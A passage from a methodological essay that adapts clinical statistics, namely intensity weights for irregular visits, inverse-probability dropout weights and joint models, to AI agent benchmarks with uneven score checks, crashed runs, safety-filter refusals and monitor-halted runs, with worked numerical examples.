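(4 × ¼ × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / (4 × ¼ + 1) = 1.0 / 2 = 0.50.

That is the correct average, because at any moment half of the runs are at 0.8 and half at 0.2.

In a case this simple, the evaluator could skip the weights, average the scores within each run, and then average the runs. This fails when scores change during a run. If every run spends half its time at a score of 0.2 with few checks and half at 0.8 with many, each run's average is too high. Intensity weights can correct this bias because they depend on the run's history at each check.

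The method works only if the log contains the reasons for checking. If nothing in the log distinguished the good runs from the poor ones, every check would get the same weight and the estimate would stay at 0.68.

Gasparini, Abrams and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed effects models for healthcare longitudinal data with an informative visiting process*, describe two clinical situations that differ in whether the reason for a visit is recorded. In one, a doctor schedules the next visit based on the patient's condition at the current one, so the reason is in the file. In the other, patients decide for themselves when to come, and their reasons usually go unrecorded. An agent that calls the scorer also decides for itself, but its transcript can contain far more about the decision than a medical file does.

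A visit model often needs more than the last recorded score. For example, an agent whose work scores 0.2 might find the main bug, fix it, and immediately run the scorer, which returns 0.8. Just before that check, the last score in the log was still 0.2. If struggling runs rarely check their scores, a model that uses only the last score assigns this check a low probability and gives the 0.8 a large weight, which can make the bias worse. The model would also have to include the edit itself, or signs of it, such as whether the agent's own tests had just started to pass.

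Even that doesn't help if the agent never checks at other times. If an agent runs the scorer only after its own tests pass, there are no scores from the periods when the tests fail, so there is nothing to weight up. The same positivity problem arises when a fault ends every struggling run.

### Runs that never check

Some runs may end without any checks. An evaluator may mistakenly leave them out because they add no scores to the weighted sum, and one who builds a data set from the scorer's output will omit them without noticing.

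Zhang, Heath and colleagues (2025) show in *Omitting patients with no follow-up leads to bias* that leaving out patients with no visits biases the estimate of γ, and therefore the weights, because these patients are evidence about how rare visits are. For any given value of γ, the weighted equation is the same with or without them. The bias shrinks when visits are more frequent or the study is longer, since fewer patients then have no visits, but collecting data on more patients does not remove it. In STAR\*D, leaving out patients with no follow-up made depression appear to improve faster than it did.

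In the score-check example, suppose the runs last one hour and the checks come at random moments, averaging four per hour in good runs and one per hour in poor runs. About 2 percent of the good runs and 37 percent of the poor runs will have no checks. Among runs with at least one check, the good ones average about 4.1 checks and the poor ones about 1.6, so the good runs seem to have checks only 2.6 times as often, instead of 4 times. Weights based on 2.6 give an estimated mean score of about 0.56 instead of 0.50.

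Evaluators can avoid this more easily than medical researchers can. Zhang and colleagues describe cohorts that researchers assembled from test results in a database, which omit people who never had the test. A harness normally has a list of every run it started, so the evaluator can begin with that list.

### When the intensity weight is unnecessary

The intensity weight has no role if only the final submission counts, no matter how unevenly the agent checked its score during the run. It also has no role if the harness scores all runs on the same fixed schedule, because every run then has the same intensity.

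The intensity weight is also unsuitable when a benchmark reports an agent's best recorded score. If the scorer is noisy, more checks give the agent more chances of a lucky high score, and weighting an average does not correct for this.

Evaluators can often create a fixed schedule even when the agent decides when to check. A harness can save a copy of the agent's files every ten minutes and grade the copies after the run. Clinical studies don't have this option, since a missed blood pressure reading can't be taken later. Saving copies requires extra storage and grading, and it won't work for tasks whose state can't be copied, such as those that use live websites. Where it is possible, it is better than weighting because the agent's own checks need no statistical correction, and evaluators don't need a record of the agent's reasons for checking.

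### Mixed models and joint models

One of the two main alternatives to weighting is a mixed model, which assigns each patient or run its own typical level, called a random effect, and estimates everything from the recorded outcomes without modeling the visits. A run with many checks doesn't dominate the average, because once its level is clear, further checks add little. Pullenayegum and Scharfstein explain that this approach is valid when the timing of visits is "ignorable", for instance when visits depend only on earlier recorded outcomes and on variables already in the model. However, the mixed model must correctly describe how outcomes vary within and between runs, whereas weighting needs a correct model of the visits.

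A joint model is designed for cases where a hidden trait affects both the outcome and the visits. Gasparini and colleagues use a pair of equations:

visit rate = *r*₀(*s*) exp(β*W* + *u*)

outcome = α*X* + θ*u* + *v* + ε

Here *s* is the time since the last visit, *W* contains the recorded predictors of visits, and *u* is a hidden trait of the patient that appears in both equations. The term *v* is a second trait that affects only the outcome, and ε is random error. If θ is zero, the hidden trait has no effect on the outcome. Intensity weights can't correct for *u* because it isn't in the record.

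Gasparini and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data sets of 200 patients each. When the hidden trait drove both visits and outcomes, the joint model did best, followed by a mixed model that ignored visit times and then by intensity weighting. The comparison somewhat favored the joint model, because the data were simulated from that model and violated the condition that weighting needs. When visits depended on the treatment and the previous outcome instead, all three methods estimated the treatment effect with little or no bias. A mixed model that adjusted for each patient's total number of visits overestimated the effect.

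They also applied the methods to kidney measurements from 36,527 patients. Weighting gave an estimated difference between men and women about seven times as large as the other methods did. This is weak evidence against weighting, because their visit model contained only gender, which was already in the outcome model, and such weights can correct very little. The gap probably reflects the difference between a method that counts every measurement separately and one that gives each patient their own level.

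A hidden trait seems less of a threat for agents than for patients. Repeated runs of the same model on the same task start under the same conditions, and the transcript records much of what later differs between them. Differences in task difficulty could affect both scores and checks, but the evaluator knows each run's task and can include it in the visit model. An evaluator can also look for remaining differences between runs by adding a random effect to the visit model, as Pullenayegum and Scharfstein did for STAR\*D, where the effect was tiny. Such a result makes a stable hidden trait less likely, but it can't rule out that agents check just after an improvement that isn't in the log.

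Sometimes a visit produces no measurement. Du, Shi and Mukherjee (2025), in *A new statistical approach for joint modeling of longitudinal outcomes*, studied the health records of 26,442 patients, of whom 90.5 percent had at least one visit but only 40.8 percent had a glucose measurement. They added a third equation to the joint model, for the chance that a visit includes the test. In their simulations, when both the visits and the testing depended on health, the existing methods they tried gave biased results and the three-part model did not.

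An agent's call to the scorer can end in a timeout or an error message. If broken code causes many of those errors, the recorded scores come disproportionately from working code, even after the evaluator has corrected for how often each run called the scorer. A weighted analysis would then have to divide by both the rate of calls and the chance that a call returns a score. If the task's rules score broken code as zero, the evaluator can record the zero instead.

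## Adding a weight for dropout

*Analysis of Semiparametric Regression Models for Repeated Outcomes* (Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao, 1995) proposed the dropout weight that Lin and colleagues later adapted to irregular visits. The weight is one divided by the probability that a person with a given history is still in the study. *Methods Based on Inverse Probability Weighting Under MAR* (Davidian, 2017) traces the basic idea to Horvitz and Thompson, who proposed it for survey sampling in 1952.

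### One probability for each step

A patient's reasons for leaving can change from month to month, and a run's risk of crashing can change from hour to hour. The method therefore builds up the probability in steps. For a run, the steps might be ten-minute blocks. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a run gets through step *k*, given that it got through the previous step and given its history up to then. The probability that it is still under observation after step *t* is

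π(*t*) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₜ,

and the dropout weight is 1/π(*t*).

Suppose a run has a 90 percent chance of lasting through the next hour if it is on track and a 40 percent chance if it is stuck. A run that is stuck after one hour and on track after two has a 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 chance of getting from hour one to hour three, so its score at hour three has a weight of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. A run that was on track both times has a 0.81 chance and a weight of 1/0.81, or about 1.2.

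*Adherence to antiretroviral therapy and drug resistance impact evolving viral suppression*, a study of young people with HIV in western Kenya, used a product of this kind. It multiplied the probabilities that a patient had their viral load measured at the first blood draw, returned for the second, and had it measured again then. It estimated these probabilities from baseline information and earlier viral loads.

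Each measurement gets the weight for the time it was taken, so a run that crashes in hour four still contributes its scores from the first three hours. Davidian also describes a simpler scheme that gives each patient a single weight, based on when they were last seen. In simulations by Preisser, Lohman and Rathouz, separate weights for each measurement generally gave more precise estimates.

*Handling drop out in longitudinal studies* (Hogan, Roy and Korkontzelou, 2004) describes a tradeoff in which weighting needs a correct dropout model but doesn't require assuming a distribution for the outcomes. This seems to suit agent evaluations, because scores on long tasks often pile up at zero or at a few partial values, which makes them hard to model, while the log may contain a lot about why runs end. The dropout model can also use information that doesn't belong in the final result, such as how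 much memory the machine had left.

### A thousand runs on one task

In an invented example, an agent runs the same task 1,000 times, and the benchmark grades each run once, at the end. After one hour, the log shows 600 runs on track and 400 stuck. If no runs crashed, 70 percent of the on-track runs and 20 percent of the stuck runs would succeed, so the true success rate is 50 percent. Crashes then end 10 percent of the on-track runs and 60 percent of the stuck ones, perhaps because stuck runs keep starting new processes until the memory is full.

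| | On track at hour one | Stuck at hour one | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would succeed without crashes | 420 | 80 | 500 |
| Crash | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Finish | 540 | 160 | 700 |
| Finish and succeed | 378 | 32 | 410 |
| Chance of finishing | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

The evaluator can see everything in this table except the second row. A completed-runs analysis gives 410/700, or 58.6 percent, which is too high because most of the missing runs were stuck. Scoring the crashes as zero gives 410/1,000, or 41 percent. That is the success rate on this unreliable server, 9 points below the rate without crashes.

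To estimate the rate without crashes, the evaluator divides each group's successes by its chance of finishing:

378 / 0.9 + 32 / 0.4 = 420 + 80 = 500.

That is 50 percent of 1,000 runs. The weights also restore the original number of runs, since 540/0.9 + 160/0.4 = 1,000. *Assessing quality of life in a randomized clinical trial* describes this weighting as creating a "pseudo-population" in which no data are missing.

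The evaluator can divide the 500 successes either by the number of runs that started or by the sum of the weights. These two totals are equal here, but they can differ when the chances of finishing come from a model or are known in advance. Suppose the evaluator knows that a stuck run has a 0.4 chance of finishing, and 170 of the 400 finish instead of the expected 160. The weights then add up to 600 + 425 = 1,025. If every finished run succeeded, dividing by 1,000 would give an impossible success rate of 102.5 percent. As Davidian points out, dividing by the sum of the weights always keeps the estimate between the lowest and highest observed outcomes.

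### Where the calculation uses missingness at random

The evaluator can calculate the chances of finishing, 540/600 and 160/400, without assuming anything about the lost outcomes. But dividing the successes by those chances assumes that, within each group, the crashed runs would have succeeded as often as the runs that finished. Dividing 378 by 0.9 adds 42 unobserved successes for the 60 on-track runs that crashed, and dividing 32 by 0.4 adds 48 for the 240 stuck runs that crashed.

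Davidian's proof has the same step in general form. Let *Y* be 1 if a run would succeed and 0 if not, let *C* be 1 if it finishes and 0 if it crashes, and let *V* be its status at hour one. The chance of finishing given that status is π(*V*). The weighted estimate averages *CY*/π(*V*) over all the runs that started. Among runs with the same *Y* and *V*, the average of *C* is simply their chance of finishing, so the expected value of the estimate is the average of

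*Y* × *P*(*C* = 1 | *Y*, *V*) / π(*V*).

If the outcomes are missing at random given *V*, then *P*(*C* = 1 | *Y*, *V*) equals π(*V*). The fraction becomes 1, leaving the average of *Y*, which is the true success rate. In the example, missing at random means that an on-track run has a 0.9 chance of finishing whether it would succeed or fail.

With several steps, the assumption has to hold at each one. Hogan and colleagues call this sequential missingness at random, which means that, given the history so far, dropout at a step does not depend on the outcome at that step or later. An evaluator therefore has to choose short enough steps. If the dropout model uses the log only once an hour, a run that gets stuck ten minutes after the hour and crashes half an hour later counts as an on-track run that crashed. The weights for on-track runs will then be wrong, even though the log recorded that the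 run was stuck.

### Why the task alone is not enough

It may be tempting to estimate the chance of finishing separately for each task and go no further. In the example, all 1,000 runs are on the same task and 700 finish, so every finished run gets the same weight, 1/0.7. Equal weights have no effect on an average:

(410 / 0.7) / (700 / 0.7) = 410 / 700 = 58.6 percent.

The dropout model has to include what happened in the first hour, because those events separate the runs likely to crash from the others. Without them, the weighted estimate is the same as the completed-runs figure and has the same bias.

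On a benchmark with many tasks, weighting by task restores a hard task's share of the average when that task loses most of its runs. But within each task, on-track runs are still overrepresented among those that finish. This remains true if the model also includes the agent's name, the time limit, or anything else that was fixed before the run began and is the same for stuck and on-track runs.

Garriga, Mesinovic and colleagues (2026) make the same point about patients in *Doubly Robust Learning of Heterogeneous Survival Treatment Effects under Time-Varying Treatments*. Dropout can carry information about the outcome when researchers account only for a patient's starting condition, even if it carries none once they account for the up-to-date record. A single dropout model based on starting information can't correct for this, so their method estimates a separate probability of staying for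 each stage.

With only two groups and one relevant moment, an evaluator could also do without weights. Among finished runs, 70 percent of those that had been on track succeeded, as did 20 percent of the others. Since 60 percent of all runs were on track, the overall success rate under the same assumption is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50 percent. Weights become more useful when the history has many features that change over time, because there are then too many kinds of run to average one by one.

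### Combining the two weights

When a log contains scores from throughout each run, an evaluator may need to correct for both uneven checking and dropout. Researchers often correct for two such problems by multiplying their weights. For studies of long-term treatments, for example, *Improving Longitudinal Targeted Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Target Trial Emulation* (Limozin, Seaman and Su, 2026) describes multiplying a weight for who gets treated by a weight for who stays in the study.

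Stefan and Pullenayegum do this for irregular visits. Let *D* be the time of dropout and *H*(*t*) the history just before time *t*. A measurement at time *t* gets the weight

*w*(*t*) = *h*(*X*(*t*)) / [exp(γ*Z*(*t*)) × *P*(*D* > *t* | *H*(*t*))].

This is Buzkova and Lumley's intensity weight with one more factor at the end of the denominator, the probability that a patient with this history has not yet dropped out. As before, exp(γ*Z*) is the relative visit rate, and *h* only keeps the weights from varying more than they need to.

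The two factors multiply because a score gets into the log only if the agent checks at that moment and the run is still going. In a short interval d*t*, the expected number of recorded checks is

exp(γ*Z*(*t*)) λ₀(*t*) d*t* × *P*(*D* > *t* | *H*(*t*)).

Dividing by both factors leaves λ₀(*t*) d*t*, which is the same for every run. In Stefan and Pullenayegum's derivation, this requires that the visit rate, given the history, does not depend on being under observation. For agents, this means that a crashed run would have kept checking its score as often as similar runs that survived.

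The example from the previous section can illustrate both corrections. Half of the runs are good, with a score of 0.8 and four checks an hour, and half are poor, with a score of 0.2 and one check an hour. Suppose half of the poor runs crash at the end of the first hour. Of 100 runs, 50 good ones and 25 poor ones remain, and in the second hour they produce about 200 scores of 0.8 and 25 scores of 0.2. The true average, over all 100 runs if none had crashed, is still 0.50.

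| Weights used | Weight of a good run's score | Weight of a poor run's score | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Intensity only | ¼ | 1 | 0.60 |
| Dropout only | 1 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Both | ¼ | 2 | 0.50 |

Either weight alone removes only part of the bias. The intensity weight still leaves poor runs underrepresented, and the dropout weight still leaves too many checks from good runs.

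### What the combined weight assumes

Stefan and Pullenayegum's method requires, among other things, that the recorded history include the reasons for both checking and dropping out.

One requirement is a known dropout time for each patient. Clinics often can't tell whether someone has left or is just late. *Sensitivity analysis for calibrated inverse probability-of-censoring weighted estimators under non-ignorable dropout* (Su, Seaman and Yiu, 2022) analyzes a study of 1,826 patients with lupus, an autoimmune disease. For 46 percent of them, the last yearly assessment was more than two years before the data ended. These patients may have dropped out, but nobody recorded a date. Stefan and Pullenayegum suggest setting a rule in such cases. For example, lupus patients should come every six months, so researchers could count a patient as having dropped out after two years without a visit.

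This is much less of a problem for agents, because a harness usually records when a run ended. The exception is a run that hangs, since a frozen process and a long computation can both go an hour without output. An evaluator could set a similar rule, but it would need to allow for the longest computation the task reasonably requires.

The visit model and the dropout model also both have to be correct, because neither makes up for errors in the other. They can use different variables, which suits agents, since free memory may predict crashes and a passing test may predict checks. An imperfect dropout model may still be worth having, because in Stefan and Pullenayegum's simulations, a moderately wrong one gave better results than ignoring dropout.

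Positivity has to hold for both staying and checking, and multiplying the weights makes near-violations worse. If one kind of run checks a tenth as often as usual and has a 10 percent chance of surviving, each of its scores gets 100 times the weight of a score from a run that checks at the usual rate and never crashes. A single unusually high score from such a run could then shift the average substantially.

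Finally, the outcome must still exist after dropout, so a simulated company's bankruptcy does not count as dropout. Stefan and Pullenayegum treat events that end the outcome as competing events, and their average at time *t* covers only patients who have not had one by then.

Some runs may end for reasons unrelated to the outcome, such as a maintenance shutdown that stops runs regardless of their progress. Stefan and Pullenayegum's method needs no weight for these endings, as long as the shutdown's timing is unrelated to the outcome among runs with the same *X*.

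### When a run can end only at a check

The formula must change if patients can leave only during a visit. This was the case in STAR\*D, where doctors could advise patients to move on to the next stage of treatment only at a visit. The agent counterpart is a harness with a monitor that checks each new score and can halt the run only at those checks.

The decision to halt or continue a run comes before the next score is due. If the history includes that decision, the estimated probability that a run is still going is 0 for every halted run and 1 for every surviving run, so no survivor gets extra weight to make up for the halted runs. Stefan and Pullenayegum therefore leave the decision out of the history and estimate this probability from the run's earlier scores and the time since its last check.

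Let *q* be the chance that the monitor halted the run at its last check, and let *S* be the chance that a run still going would have made no check since then. The probability that the run is still going is

*S* / [*S* + *q* / (1 − *q*)].

A run may have no recent checks because the monitor halted it or because the agent has not checked again yet. By Bayes' rule, the longer the time since the last check, the more likely it is that the monitor has halted the run.

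Suppose that *q* is 0.2 and that runs check their scores once an hour on average, at random moments. Right after a check, the probability that the run is still going is 0.8. After an hour of silence it is 0.60, and after two hours it is 0.35. A score that arrives after two hours of silence therefore gets a dropout weight of about 2.8, because it also represents the many halted runs with the same record.

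The step-by-step product also works, with each check as a step, if the log records every check and the evaluator knows or can estimate the monitor's chance of halting a run at each one. A run that has survived three checks, each with a 20 percent chance of halting it, gets a weight of 1/0.8³, or about 1.95, however long it has been quiet. This calculation is simpler, and the weight doesn't grow while the agent is busy with a long piece of work. Neither calculation helps if the monitor always halts runs below a certain score, because that violates positivity.

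## Are halted runs missing at random? The causes one by one

A dropout weight gives the right answer only if halted runs are missing at random given the history the evaluator uses. Whether they are depends on why each run ended. For each cause, an evaluator can ask what triggered the ending, whether the log records the trigger, and whether the trigger is related to the outcome in ways the log doesn't capture.

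An unlogged trigger biases a weighted estimate only if it is also related to how the run would have turned out. A power failure, for example, may leave no trace in the transcript, but it doesn't bias the estimate because it halts good and bad runs alike.

The classification below rests on how each cause works, not on measurements.

| Cause | Trigger | Usually in the log | Missing at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
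| Host failure | Fault in a machine or network | Time and error message | Plausible, given the time and the run's length so far |
| Rate limit | Too many requests from one account | Time of each request | Plausible, given the agent's pace and the time of day |
| Memory kill | Memory use above a limit | The kill, often not the memory use | Only if logged actions explain why memory use and success go together |
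| Malformed output | A message the harness can't parse | The full message | Plausible, given the transcript before that message |
| Full context window | Length of the transcript | The length | Yes, but no run continues past the limit |
| Safety filter | Content of a request | The refusal, sometimes its category | Plausible, but some topics have almost no survivors |
| Automatic monitor | A score computed from the run | The score, if the evaluator saves it | Yes, if the monitor uses only the log |
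| Person | A judgment | Often only the fact of stopping | Doubtful |
| Skipped repeat | Scores of earlier repeats | The scores and the rule | Yes |

### Why the log might be enough

An agent's log can contain every command the agent ran and every reply it got, whereas a clinic's file omits most of what happens to a patient between visits.

A more basic difference is that patients already vary before they drop out, in ways that no file records. A language model draws each output at random from probabilities that depend on its context, the text it takes as input. Two runs with the same context and machine state therefore have the same chance of eventual success, even if one is about to crash. If the crash depends only on that shared history and on luck, it carries no information about the unseen outcome, because the events that would have decided the outcome haven't happened yet.

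The argument that outcomes are missing at random is strongest when a program halts runs by a rule that uses only the log, because this makes it true by construction. Statisticians call such a rule ignorable, meaning a correct model of the outcomes given the log is valid without a model of the halting.

Logs also contain a lot of information about outcomes. *EarlyEval* uses two classifiers, one for success and one for failure, and halts a run when either is confident enough. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, it halted about 35 percent of runs and predicted their outcomes with 95 percent accuracy, although the classifiers were not trained on runs from the agent under test. Unlogged influences can therefore matter little in those runs. They could matter much more in the other 65 percent, where the classifiers never became confident.

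### Host failures and rate limits

When the process running an Inspect evaluation dies, the log loses the runs still in progress and can also lose finished runs that Inspect had not yet written to it. UK AISI explains that Inspect keeps these finished runs in a separate database for three days, during which an evaluator can recover them. Whether a finished run was waiting in that database depends on when it ended, which has little to do with its score.

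Runs don't hit rate limits entirely at random, because an agent that makes many short requests reaches them sooner than one that makes a few long ones. The log records the time of each request, so a dropout model can include the agent's request rate. By default, Inspect keeps retrying requests that the provider rejects, so a rate limit usually slows a run and ends it only if a time limit then expires.

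The time of day may also matter. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) mentions that pass rates seemed to fluctuate over the day, probably because the provider's servers respond more slowly under heavy traffic, though Anthropic did not formally measure this effect. An evaluator can allow for it by including the time of day in the dropout model and spreading each model's runs over several days.

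Many evaluators restart runs that crash, which fills every gap in the results but can leave the bias in place. In the previous section's example of a thousand runs, 50 percent would succeed if none crashed, but stuck runs crash more often, so 58.6 percent of the finished runs succeed. If the evaluator restarts every crashed run from the beginning until it finishes, the final results have the same distribution as runs that finish on the first try. The expected success rate is therefore still 58.6 percent, even though no results are missing.

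UK AISI warns that restarts can shift results if a bug affects only certain inputs, since those inputs get more attempts. It recommends checking whether restarted samples score differently from the rest. That check can reveal differences between tasks, but it would show no difference in the example, because restarted and uninterrupted runs would both succeed 58.6 percent of the time. The evaluator needs to keep the logs of the crashed attempts and count those attempts as halted runs.

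### Anthropic's experiment with memory limits

Out-of-memory crashes are harder to classify, because the agent's own choices affect how much memory it uses. Anthropic studied them after noticing that its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks failed because of errors in the containers, the sealed-off environments in which agents work. Most of these errors were unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

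A container system uses two memory settings, the amount it guarantees a container and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the benchmark's recommended figure for each task, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed that figure temporarily.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks.

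| Change in setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict to three times the recommended resources | 5.8% to 2.1% | No clear change (*p* = 0.40) |
| Three times to no cap | Down another 1.6 points | Up almost 4 points |
| Strict to no cap | 5.8% to 0.5% | Up 6 points (*p* < 0.01) |

Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40 percent of the time (*p* = 0.40). Anthropic's explanation for the flat stretch is that most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, because the agent was exploring but was not on the way to a correct solution when it ran out of memory.

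If that is right, discarding the crashed runs makes the model look better than it is. Suppose 60 percent of the finished runs succeed under the strict setting. Counting the crashes as failures gives 56.5 percent, which is close to the truth if nearly all the crashed runs would have failed. Discarding them gives 60 percent, and so does weighting for dropout without distinguishing promising runs from hopeless ones.

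The scores are weak evidence for this explanation. By subtraction, success rose by about 2 points between the strict and threefold settings, while errors fell by 3.7 points. Taken at face value, about half of the rescued runs succeeded. But with *p* = 0.40, the standard error of the rise is roughly 2.4 points, so the data are compatible with anything from none to all of the rescued runs succeeding. Anthropic's observations of the runs are better evidence, though it does not report how many runs it examined or how it judged them.

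Above three times the recommended resources, success rose by almost 4 points. The fall in errors would explain only 1.6 of those points, even if every rescued run had succeeded. Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory, such as installing large software packages or running memory-intensive tests. Success improved noticeably on tasks such as rstan-to-pystan and compile-compcert.

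This makes the estimand "success had the container not been killed" ambiguous, because its value depends on how much memory the container would have had. The value is higher with unlimited memory than with three times the recommended memory. Weighting the runs that survived the strict limit can't recover the higher value, because some successful approaches were not possible under that limit.

The effect depends on the benchmark. When Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten runs of each, scores were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. It recommends setting the guaranteed memory and the kill threshold separately, far enough apart to absorb brief spikes but close enough that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

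### Could the task alone explain the crashes?

Perhaps hard tasks need more memory and the agent also fails them more often. If so, the crashes would happen mainly on tasks that the agent fails anyway, and weighting by task would be enough. Anthropic's published figures don't break the crashes down by task, so testing this would require the full data.

Suppose 40 percent of runs on a task crash under the strict setting, and half of the surviving runs succeed, so the success rate across all runs is 30 percent. Under the threefold setting, none crash. If the task alone explains the crashes, the runs that no longer crash should also succeed half the time, and the success rate should rise to 50 percent. If it stays near 30 percent, the crashed runs were worse than the survivors on the same task, and the task alone doesn't explain the crashes.

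One of Anthropic's examples suggests that runs halted by a lack of memory often won't be missing at random. The task bn-fit-modify asks for a Bayesian network, a model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing many Python packages, and under tight limits the container runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Others avoid the problem by doing the mathematics with Python's standard library. Anthropic describes this as a difference between models, but if runs of a single model also differed this way, its crashes would depend on the approach taken in each run.

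The installation command would appear in the log, so a dropout model could include it. But if every run that tries the large installation crashes, none are left to weight and positivity fails. Weighting by task would still produce an estimate, but it would use runs that avoided the large installation to represent those that tried it, and there is no particular reason to think the two approaches succeed equally often.

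Repeated runs of the same task can end differently. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. Scores based on one run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. Variation was substantial even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose its most likely next word. The task alone therefore doesn't determine the outcome, so events within a run could affect both crashes and success, though the variation doesn't show that they do.

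### A benchmark whose failures clustered

In one study of ordinary statistical programs, rather than agents, the task and the method explained most of the lost runs. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compared ten survival models, which predict the time until an event such as a death or a machine breakdown. It fitted each model to 49 datasets under three tuning criteria, for a total of 1,470 experiments, each limited to 15 hours.

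Between 48 and 56 of the 490 combinations of model and dataset failed, depending on the criterion, and the failures were heavily clustered. All 15 combinations that ran out of memory involved CoxTime or SurvTRACE, and eight of them were SurvTRACE on datasets with more than 1,000 features. Numerical errors affected only the plain Cox model, the classical method in the field. Some slow models ran out of time on large datasets.

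Dening and colleagues repeated their main analysis using only the datasets on which every model finished, and their main findings did not change. This is reassuring about those datasets, but it can't show how the models would have compared on the largest datasets, where the failures were concentrated.

The model and the dataset explain most of these failures, and both are recorded, so it is plausible that the results are missing at random. But where a model always fails on a certain kind of dataset, there are no successful results to give extra weight. The task probably explains less about why agents fail, because an agent may choose an approach that needs few resources in one run and many in the next, whereas these statistical programs perform much the same computation each time they get the same data.

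### Malformed output and full context windows

Infrastructure failures are becoming less common on some benchmarks. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0 and raised every task's time limit to eight hours. The remaining errors are largely refusals and replies that exceed the output token limit. These depend on what the model does, so they are harder to treat as random.

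When a run ends because the harness can't parse a tool call, the log contains the exact message that caused it. The history used for the dropout model should stop just before that message, as it does before a monitor's decision to halt a run. Two runs with the same transcript up to that point have the same chance of producing a malformed message, and whether either produces one depends on random sampling.

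Sometimes a model makes the same formatting mistake almost every time, as the smallest Nemotron model did in AGIBenchmark, and few or no runs survive. The evaluator then has to fix the parser or count the runs as failures.

It helps if the harness records the cause in a standard form. UK AISI's Inspect framework has separate codes for a malformed response, a refusal, an empty reply, a grading model failure and a scoring code failure. When an evaluator averages several attempts at a task, Inspect can discard the codes if they differ between attempts. A dropout model should therefore use the records of individual attempts, which keep the codes.

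A reply that exceeds its token limit is harder to interpret when the model's reasoning is hidden, because the log may show that the model used its whole allowance but not whether it was close to a solution. In Terminal-Bench's leaderboard runs, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and had trouble staying within its output limit. The benchmark's team had not turned on a setting that allows up to 128,000 output tokens. Turning it on might have prevented some of these endings.

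A run may also end when its transcript fills the model's context window, the limit on how much text the model can take in at once. This ending depends only on the transcript's length, but as with a limit on steps or time, no run continues past the limit. Some harnesses avoid it by replacing older parts of the transcript with a summary. Anthropic's (2026) system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes this approach on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The harness condensed the transcript each time it reached 200,000 tokens, so a run could use 10 million tokens despite a window of 1 million. The agent's later behavior depends on the summary, so the log has to include it.

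Some runs are missing because an input file was too large. On GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long business documents, the company Surge AI averaged scores only over completed runs and dropped PDF files larger than 32 megabytes, the most that Anthropic's interface accepts. In its own runs, Anthropic shortened such files instead. A file's size is known before the run begins, so the reason for the loss is fully observed. But weighting can't correct for the loss, because no completed run read one of these files in full.

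### Refusals and safety filters

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has additional filters. Anthropic says these react to requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, and to attempts to copy the model's abilities. By default, a developer who connects to the model directly gets a refusal labeled with a category. In some other interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the software emits an event to mark the switch.

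A filter is a program that takes the request as input, so the data lost when it halts a run are in principle missing at random given the request's text. The log also needs to include the date, because Anthropic can change the filters at any time.

The larger difficulty is positivity. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of questions about biology and cybersecurity. Its answers on other subjects can't substitute for the missing answers on these two.

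Another model's scores can help show whether the refused tasks were unusually hard. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the filters diverted about 35 percent of tasks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 passed 23.8 percent of the tasks that Fable 5 completed by itself and 24.0 percent of the whole set, so the diverted tasks were about as hard for GPT-5.5 as the others. Fable 5 could still be unusually good or bad at them.

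Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a rare case where scores with and without filters can be compared. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) gives Fable 5's score as 84.3 percent, with refusals in 20.9 percent of runs, which Opus 4.8 then took over. Mythos 5, without the filters, scored 88 percent according to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarizes the system card. If the filters made no difference to the other 79.1 percent of runs, the whole 3.7-point gap comes from the runs that Opus 4.8 took over. Mythos 5's success rate on those runs would then be about 18 points higher than the rate Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 achieved together. This estimate is rough because each score has a margin of error of a couple of points.

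Anyone with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could directly test whether halted runs are missing at random. They would estimate the unfiltered success rate by weighting the runs that Fable 5 finished alone, then compare that estimate with Mythos 5's actual score. Few outside evaluators could do this, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners.

An evaluator can also avoid refusals by removing the tasks that trigger them. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from version 4.0 for this reason. The resulting score has less missing data but covers a narrower set of tasks.

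### Monitors and people who stop runs

An automatic monitor with a fixed threshold, as in *EarlyEval*, halts every run that crosses it, so no similar runs continue that could be weighted to stand in for the halted ones. *EarlyEval* fills in the predicted outcome instead, which shifted agents' success rates on SWE-bench Verified by an average of 1.1 points. An evaluator who wants to use weights could let a random tenth of the flagged runs continue and count each of them ten times.

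Some monitors use information outside the transcript, such as live memory readings or measurements from inside the model. The runs they halt are still missing at random if the harness saves the monitor's score at every step and the evaluator uses it in the dropout model.

A person's decision to stop a run is harder to reconstruct than an automatic monitor's. A supervisor who sees only the transcript may behave much like a monitor. But people also notice that a server seems unreliable, look at half-finished files, or remember how the same model failed yesterday. If that knowledge isn't in the log and helps predict the outcome, the outcomes are missing not at random.

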